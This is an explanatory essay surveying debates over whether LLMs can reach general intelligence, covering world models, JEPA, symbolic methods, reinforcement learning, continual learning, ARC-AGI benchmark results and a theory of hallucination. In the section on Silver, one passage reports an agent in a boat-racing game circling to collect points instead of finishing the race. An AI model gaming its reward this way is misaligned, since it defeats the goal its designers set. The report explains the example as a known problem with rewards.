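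Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Because of these flaws, closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

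Transformer fairly calls the evidence mixed, but the two results are more consistent than they seem. Li's network learned from random games, which reach many unusual positions. In Vafa's study, networks trained on random routes through the city formed much better maps than those trained on efficient routes. A driver who only takes the best route learns little about the side streets. So next-token prediction can produce a world model, at least in a small closed world, but accurate predictions don't guarantee one.

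Vafa and others extended this work to planetary orbits in 2025. Their network predicted the orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems yielded different wrong laws. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only for orbits. A frontier LLM trains on far more varied data, including physics textbooks, so none of these experiments measures how good its world model is. But they do show that a next-token predictor can have a world model.

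### JEPA: predicting a summary instead of the data

LeCun argues that generative prediction works for text but fails on continuous, noisy data such as video. A generative model predicts the missing data itself in full detail, such as every pixel in the next frame of a video. If a ball might roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average error is a blur between the two.

His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers, and turns what it sees next into another list. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, given the action taken in between:

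error = distance between Predictor(Encoder(now), action) and Encoder(next)

Training lowers this error. The encoder can drop unpredictable or irrelevant details, such as leaves moving behind the ball. But it could also produce the same list for every image, which would bring the error to zero without the system learning anything. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it with additional training rules, such as one that forces the lists for different images to spread out.

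(The design sits awkwardly with LeCun's arithmetic about the four-year-old. It assumes that much of what reaches the eye is not worth predicting, while the arithmetic counts every byte of it.)

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of various sequences of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on LLMs, which he says go straight from a situation to an action without being able to predict its effect. His claim is hard to reconcile with models that write out and compare possible steps before acting. But these models make their predictions in words, which may be of little help in physical tasks such as gripping a cup.

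The best evidence for JEPA is a robot experiment that Meta published before LeCun left. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on about a million hours of video, then used a version that takes actions into account to control robot arms in two labs. The arms had to handle objects with no further training for the task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that they reached a target position every time, with these average success rates on harder tasks:

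| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move it while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

The samples were probably small. Every score from each lab is a multiple of 10%, as ten attempts would give, and the arms oddly moved a box to a new place more often than they grasped one. For the pick-up task, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the system did not work out the order of steps. The results are respectable for a robot in an unfamiliar lab, but far below the ability of the ten-year-old in LeCun's slides, who can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without practice. The million hours of video V-JEPA 2 trained on is also about 60 times what the four-year-old in his example has seen, so a shortage of visual data can't explain the gap between the system and a child.

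LeCun and academic colleagues have since built LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large general-purpose models. LeCun's larger aim is planning at several levels at once. In his example, a man in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to walk down to the street. The slides present this as a long-term vision, and Transformer notes that planning with world models has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs has no product to judge. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

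### World Labs and the generative route

Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that generate scenes, which LeCun says a world model should not do. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, founded World Labs in 2024 to give AI a better sense of three-dimensional space. In September 2026 it launched a model that the company says can turn a few photographs into a consistent 3D scene and produce up to a minute of video along any camera path. From a single ground-level photo of a garden, the model generated an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but the surroundings were invented. With two more photos, it reproduced the whole scene.

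World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a transformer that generates "what comes next" from text, images, video and 3D data, and reports that it improves with more training compute. This undercuts LeCun's claim that generative prediction can't cope with video, and it is not much of an argument against scaling.

It is less clear whether such a model understands what it draws. World Labs wrote that the output of Google's Genie 3 and of one of its own earlier models showed "what a viewer would see, not what is". A city might look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tried to drive through it. Atlas appears to have improved on this by keeping the geometry of a scene consistent, but that is different from predicting what happens when a robot leans on a shelf. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that the chipmaker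 AMD had agreed that same month to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. The price suggests that AMD expects a market for the technology, which could exist whether or not LLMs turn out to be a dead end.

### Marcus: networks need explicit symbols

Marcus's argument is older than LLMs. In work he published in 1998, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it returned 1110, because its training had never required a 1 as the last digit. A person shown the same examples would guess that the output equals the input and apply that rule to any number.

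Marcus concluded that neural networks in general do well on cases that resemble their training data and break down outside it. He argued that a rule such as "output equals input" needs a variable, a symbol that can stand for any value, including ones the learner has never met. He thought general intelligence needs explicit symbols because it has to cope with the unfamiliar, and that training a network on more examples won't supply them. He still held this view when he described a paper by Apple researchers on reasoning models as "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM), though he added that the paper's argument had a weakness.

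The claim about generalisation is very hard to test on a modern LLM. An LLM can copy odd numbers, but its training data includes many examples of copying, so this is little evidence that it can generalise. Critics can attribute any success to similar problems in the training data, while supporters can argue that the next model will be trained on enough data to fix any failure. Testing whether a model generalises or relies on similar examples requires problems that people devise after its training and that differ from anything already published.

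The claim about symbols is easier to answer, because a model that can write and run a program can use explicit variables, and "return x" works for every x. Marcus can treat this as a concession, since an LLM with a programming language attached combines a neural network with rules and symbols, which makes it a neurosymbolic system. By that standard, most of today's coding agents are neurosymbolic, and Marcus was right that symbols would help. But developers didn't have to build symbols into the network. They gave it a tool, and it learned when to use the tool, much as one would expect from the Bitter Lesson.

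More deliberate combinations of neural networks and symbolic programs have a mixed record. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof pairs a neural network that suggests steps in a proof with Lean, a program that checks each step by fixed rules. It reached silver-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with a leading neural system, the pair scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. So far, symbolic search has offered low cost and readable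 reasoning more than greater ability, and Case and Danger don't recommend returning to symbolic methods alone.

### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

Sutton objects that language models learn by imitation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a learner with a goal can tell good actions from bad ones by trying them and seeing what happens. Next-token prediction involves no such goal. The model learns to predict what a person would write next, and its prediction has no effect on what comes next. It therefore learns what people say about the world but not the consequences of its own actions in it.

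This describes pretraining well, but it is less accurate for a model that has also been through reinforcement learning, where the goal is to pass a test and the consequence of writing a bad program is failing it. Imitation may even make that training possible. A network that had never seen human code would almost never write a working program by chance, so there would be almost no successes to reward. Pretraining raises the odds enough for trial and error to begin.

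Sutton's current position allows for some of this. He thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a system learns in advance is only an approximation it has to keep correcting. They therefore call synthetic data "a big mistake". The hypothesis is a reasonable answer to the point about reinforcement learning, because practice tasks come from a simulator of some kind and a released model's weights no longer change. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, the two have founded Oak Lab to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power consumption of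 a human brain. The part of Sutton's argument that still stands is mostly his demand for learning after release, which many people who are optimistic about LLMs also want.

David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to do without human data entirely. He wants to follow the example of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and a network that played at random. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used those estimates to look ahead. The system played millions of games against itself and adjusted the network to match the search results and the outcomes of the games. It beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, without having seen any human games.

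AlphaZero showed that a system can become superhuman without imitating anyone. But chess has exact rules, a clear winner at the end of every game, and a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run. A system that learned medicine this way would need patients to experiment on, or a simulator as complex as a patient, which nobody can build if the big world hypothesis is right. Rewards are also easy to get wrong, and a system that learns only from rewards lacks the information about what people mean that an LLM gets from text. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer describes, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points because this scored more than finishing the race.

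Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and was valued at $5 billion by September, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company has also arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, through Google Cloud, to train what it calls "superlearners". It has no product and has yet to show that the method works outside games. Silver has written that language, video and code generation "will succeed in my absence", so he does not claim that LLMs will fail.

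### Cao and Zahavy: recombination and new concepts

Cao, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that an LLM is like "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters tighten the mesh, but some holes always remain. He argues that the human mind keeps revising its own graph of concepts, which may be how people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. An LLM's weights are fixed once training ends, so it can recombine what it has stored but can't add a new concept on its own.

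The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Fixed weights limit what a model can do in one pass, but its output becomes part of its input, so it can define a new term and reason with it later in the text. People do something similar with a fixed alphabet. The model loses the new concept when the text is gone, which is a real limitation of its memory but not of its ability to invent concepts.

It is also not obvious that recombination differs from invention. Cao's co-founder at Unreasonable Labs, the MIT engineer Markus Buehler, told The Information that LLMs cannot make scientific discoveries on their own. He said that many discoveries come from applying a theory from one field to a problem in another, and gave the example of John Hopfield, who in 1982 used an idea from condensed matter physics to design a neural network that could store memories. But this kind of discovery recombines existing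 knowledge, and a system trained on the literature of every field should be good at that.

Unreasonable Labs, which has raised $13.5 million, combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning to propose hypotheses and experiments. In its best-known demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced printable designs for something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. The demonstration shows that the system is useful, but gives no sign that it reached a concept an ordinary LLM couldn't have.

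Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, makes a more careful version of the case in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). He borrows three kinds of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy says LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does. But he argues that they can't invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

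Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly all the data, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to reduce. Deduction couldn't help either, because Einstein needed new axioms, which can't be deduced. According to Zahavy, Einstein found them by imagining physical sensations. A person in a lift that accelerates through empty space would feel exactly as if gravity were pulling him down, so perhaps acceleration and gravity are the same. LLMs have no sensations, and Zahavy concludes that they need a world model in which to run such experiments.

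The premise about missing errors is weaker than it looks, because a contradiction between theories is also an error signal, even if the data fit. Zahavy himself says that Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's action at a distance and newer field theories, and that an AI could plausibly find such contradictions in the scientific literature.

The premise about sensation has drawn more criticism. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy in discrete units, an idea that no bodily experience suggested to him. They also cite a reply to Zahavy about Richard Feynman, who later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. The history of Planck's idea is even less favourable to Zahavy than Balani and Panda suggest when they say he was reacting to a theory that predicted infinite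 energy. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of heat radiation, and arrived at discrete units only when he looked for an assumption that would explain it.

Balani and Panda think that LLMs lack a physical mechanism that penalizes a mistaken belief enough to make the model abandon it. They report that as tasks got harder, accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while the spread of the models' probabilities hardly changed. This is a good reason to worry that models don't detect when they are failing, but a weak reason to think that physics prevents them from revising a theory, since people have also held false theories for centuries without any physical penalty.

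Zahavy's paper contains no experiment, and others have so far tested only parts of the question. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides his "jump" into four steps and gives models problems whose constraints rule out the obvious way to continue a pattern and leave one correct alternative. Models sometimes completed the second step, which is to reject the obvious answer and find the right one. The study did not measure the later steps, which concern whether a new structure agrees with later observations and whether one jump can build on another. The problems also supplied the constraints, and coming up with those was arguably Einstein's main contribution.

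*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) raises a difficulty for any such test. It compares an LLM to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to an old format. A hypothesis that looks original may have a precedent somewhere in the training text, as the butterfly lattice did. The cleanest solution would be to train a model on nothing written after 1906, the year before Einstein began work on gravity, and see whether it could arrive at his theory. But the surviving text from before then is a small fraction of what a modern LLM trains on, so if the model failed, researchers could not be sure that its architecture was the cause.

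## The view that a few discoveries are missing

Other researchers share some of these doubts but don't want to replace LLMs. They expect these models to be a large part of any general intelligence and think that one or two ideas are still missing. They most often name continual learning, which would let a model make lasting improvements from experience after its release.

In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, Hassabis gave even odds that such ideas are needed, and also said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He didn't say how large an innovation must be to count as a big idea, so the two outcomes are closer than they sound. Training models to write out their reasoning could count as either, because *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares its importance to that of the transformer, but developers added it to existing LLMs without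 replacing them. It is the middle view's best precedent, though supporters of scaling also claim it as evidence for their view.

### Sutskever: people learn better from less

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever spoke of a return to the "age of research." He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would improve models without transforming them, so companies will have to find new ways to train them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

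Sutskever's main complaint, quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This training might explain why a model that wins contests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

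One reply is that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This is reasonable but not certain, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging space and quantity. Part of this better way of learning may be a value function, here meaning an inner sense of whether things are going well, which lets a learner change approach before seeing the final result. Sutskever declined to say how he would build a better learner.

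Sutskever also questions the usual goal of building an AGI that knows how to do everything. He says people are not AGIs in this sense, because they lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning. He would rather release a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but learns each job by doing it.

### Patel and Karpathy: models don't learn on the job

Patel reached a similar view by trying to use LLMs for his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he wrote that models were passable at tasks such as rewriting transcripts, but never got better at them as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, but no instructions would be good enough for a student to play from them alone.

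He granted that a model may start out better than the average new employee. But he argued that it does not improve over the next six months as a person would, and that this improvement is most of what makes an employee valuable. He also thought that solving the problem would have dramatic effects, because copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that working out such problems would take about a decade. He described the knowledge in a model's weights as a hazy recollection of its training text, and the text in its context window as its working memory. People seem to move some of the day's experience from working memory into long-term memory, perhaps during sleep, but an LLM has no such step and starts each session from the same point. He also thought models memorise too much, and wanted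 to strip out most of the facts and keep a small "cognitive core" that can think and look things up. Chollet and colleagues also list a way to separate knowledge from reasoning among the ideas still needed.

### Substitutes for lasting memory

Suppose a firm uses an LLM to prepare invoices, and its staff correct 200 small errors in the first month. A human bookkeeper would remember many of the corrections and learn which clients are fussy and which unusual orders need a phone call. The LLM's weights don't change, so any improvement has to come from something outside them.

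The simplest substitute is a long context, which means keeping every correction in the text the model is processing. The model can then use all of them together, and often does so well. But a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that a fuller context can slightly impair performance. The text also eventually reaches the model's maximum length.

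At that point the system can have the model write a summary and continue from it, which OpenAI calls compaction, or save notes in a file for the next session. Notes are inexpensive, and staff can read and correct them. But they contain only the information the model selected, and a sense of how to handle fussy clients may be as hard to put into words as saxophone technique.

With retrieval, the system doesn't have to choose in advance, because it can keep every correction and look up the relevant ones. This works well for a rule about a named client, but less well for a pattern spread across 30 corrections, because no single correction states the pattern for the search to match.

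Only retraining changes the weights. A developer can add recent material and release a new version some months later, but 200 corrections are a tiny fraction of trillions of training tokens, and the firm may not want its clients' details in a model that everyone uses. The firm could instead have a private copy trained on its own corrections, but this runs into the main technical obstacle to continual learning.

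### Catastrophic forgetting and recent methods

A neural network stores what it has learned across shared weights. When it trains on something new, gradient descent adjusts those weights to reduce the new errors, without protecting older skills that depend on them. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

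Pretraining mostly avoids the problem by mixing all its material together. The same trick, called replay, works later if the developer still has the old data and can afford to keep training on it. Another approach, which DeepMind published in 2017, is to penalise changes to important weights:

new penalty = error on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of F × (w − w_old)²

Here w is a weight's current value, w_old is its value after the earlier task, F estimates how much the earlier task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. But each new task makes more weights harder to change, which leaves less room to learn.

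Several newer methods work on language models:

- In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them, and rewarded it for notes that helped. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it got worse at earlier passages as new ones came in.
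- *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) gives a model a large bank of memory entries and updates only those most specific to the new facts. Learning new facts cut the model's score on older questions by 11%, compared with 89% when every weight could change.
- *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) shows the model a worked example, then trains it to give the same kind of answer without the example. The model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

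The last method comes closest to what Karpathy wanted, since it moves something from the text into the weights. Together these results show that a language model can avoid severe forgetting. The methods still fall well short of Patel's employee, who learns from months of mixed and sometimes wrong feedback that nobody has sorted into lessons. There are also practical obstacles, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one its developer tested for safety, and a separate set of weights for every customer costs more to run than a shared one.

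### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Most benchmarks can't show whether a model learns, because a right answer may reflect knowledge from training. In line with his definition of intelligence, Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns a task it has not seen before.

In version 1, from 2019, each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape". The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, with two attempts. The score is the share of correct answers. The puzzles assume only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Version 2, from 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules, and takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

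Version 3 replaces the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, a few keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and deliberately different. Each game has several levels, and for each level the player finishes,

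level score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the player took)²

up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. A player who needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

This scoring may have made early models look less capable than they were. A model would score 0.7% if it finished the first level of every five-level game but took three times as many actions as a person, and that is more than any frontier model scored at launch.

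The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores

According to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces, scores on version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet took these results to show an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown.

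The best small systems on version 2 changed their weights during the test. This method, called test-time training, briefly trains a network on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Nvidia's team used it to win the 2025 contest, scoring 24% with a network of 4 billion parameters at $0.20 a puzzle. Another entry, CompressARC, had only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, but it still solved 20% of version 1's evaluation set, so a neural network can learn something useful from three examples. However, CompressARC started every puzzle from random weights, so it carried nothing it learned over to the next one.

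Large models with fixed weights then overtook these systems.

| Date | Model | Version 2 | Version 3, standard setup | Version 3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
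| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on single models. The standard-setup scores for November come from two posts by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Results* doesn't label its setups, but Fable's standard score was 79%, so its 97.7% must come from a different setup. The leading models now score far above the average person on version 2, whose score was 66% according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* and 60% in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

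### What the standard and adapted setups measure

Both setups keep the model's weights fixed, but they differ in what the model retains during a game. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface. OpenAI found that this interface discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

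On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one approach for every company's official scores so that the comparison is fair. It has since decided to publish both a standard score, for which the model has to select what to write down, and an adapted score, for which it uses the memory system its developer built for it. The adapted score is closer to how people take the test, since they don't forget their plan after every move.

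People often mix up scores from the two setups. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its 99.9% from the adapted setup circulated next to Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large increase.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. Memory mattered more than extra thinking, as Patel and Karpathy might have expected. But the memory consisted of saved text and summaries, the kind of substitutes they considered inadequate. These substitutes are evidently enough for tasks about as long as one of these games, which people finish in 20 minutes or less. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they would be enough for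 a job that lasts six months.

### New skill, or practice at this kind of puzzle?

The rise in scores could mean that models have become good at learning new tasks, or that developers have trained them on many similar ones.

There is good evidence that models have been trained on puzzles similar to those in version 2. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't say which colour each number stands for. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the test's own colour code. ARC data must therefore have been well represented in its training, though Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether Google did this on purpose or how much it helped. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of them. The model will then have practised the same kinds of puzzle as the private ones,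 even if it has never seen those exact puzzles.

The drop in scores from version 2 to version 3 is further evidence. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3. According to a scorecard published with Astra's results and quoted by the Hacker News commenter intenex, Sol would have scored an estimated 30% or so on version 3 with OpenAI's memory settings, so memory explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. If high scores on version 2 reflected a general ability to pick up new tasks, these models should have scored higher on version 3.

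(Some of the early trouble may have had nothing to do with learning. *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* is the subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a handcrafted strategy in the same format. A handcrafted strategy could also help a model read the grid, so this doesn't quite settle the matter.)

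The case for real learning is much stronger on version 3. Astra had not seen the private games, yet it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes show how it did this. In one game, it recorded the length of each mechanism and then a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The large benefit from memory also suggests real learning, because a model that already knew the games would gain little from remembering what it had just worked out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated that an OpenAI model was building symbolic models of the world, but called the robustness of that ability "THE key question".

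Both explanations are probably partly right. Developers may have trained models on many invented games, which taught them how to explore an unfamiliar one, and the models then learned each private game's rules on the spot. People who have played many video games also pick up new ones faster. But Chollet's definition also depends on how much experience a system needed to become good at learning, and companies don't publish how many practice games they used. Astra's efficiency in actions is therefore only part of the evidence needed. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

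### How Chollet reads the results

Chollet considers the rise real progress. When version 3 came out, he expected a frontier model to master it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. Astra took about six months. In a post that another commenter quotes in the same Hacker News thread, he wrote that progress had been roughly twice as fast as he expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also moved his AGI forecast earlier. His forecast for version 3 allowed for targeting, so the speed alone can't show which explanation is right.

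ARC Prize also admitted it was wrong to expect that people would keep their lead in action efficiency once models could finish the games. It still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Before Astra appeared, Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, had similarly told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that failing the test would rule out AGI but passing it would not prove it.

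Chollet would consider AGI to have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people, which suggests that tasks that meet Chollet's description are getting harder to find, at least among short ones that fit on a screen.

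## Can false statements be trained away?

Language models often fail to say "I don't know" when they don't know the answer. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer was a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

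*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. If so, hallucination is a limit of the training method, and developers could remove much of it by changing what they reward. Other researchers claim to have proved that no training method could eliminate it.

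### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Their imaginary test is half valid statements from the training text and half false ones drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. They assume the training text contains no errors, so real models should do worse than their result suggests.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The tester accepts a statement if its probability is above a cut-off and rejects it otherwise. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. For any model,

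rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, and E is the number of plausible false ones. δ is the difference between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof covers the test's two kinds of error. If the test accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the test rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, and δ is small, the model also puts about 10% of its own probability on statements below the cut-off. Most of that 10% falls on falsehoods, because the valid statements below the cut-off are few and each has a probability smaller than the cut-off. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up only half of the test.

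For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". The other 364 dates are false, so V/E is about 0.5%. Pretraining tends to keep δ small too, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements will therefore write false ones at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

This argument applies to any system that learns to reproduce the distribution of text, whether or not it uses a transformer or predicts one token at a time. A new network design therefore wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

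### What the birthday example shows

The bound matters only where valid and false statements are hard to tell apart. A model can learn spelling from its patterns and Einstein's birthday from its many appearances in the training text, but most people's birthdays follow no pattern and appear there rarely or never.

Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model, which has been through pretraining only, imitates text in which people usually state the date, so it states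 one too. For birthdays it has never seen, it will be right about one time in 365. Its overall error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

The model may remember all of the once-mentioned birthdays, which serve only to estimate how many birthdays it never saw. More training text helps to the extent that it repeats facts, but it also introduces new people with their own birthdays.

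The full theorem has another correction, which depends on N, the number of birthday statements in the training text:

error rate ≥ share mentioned once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This holds with at least 99% probability. With 20% mentioned once and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is 7.7% for a million statements, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion, so 20% is a fair approximation for large bodies of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model need not do much worse than this.

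Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. False claims in the training text also cause errors, as do problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

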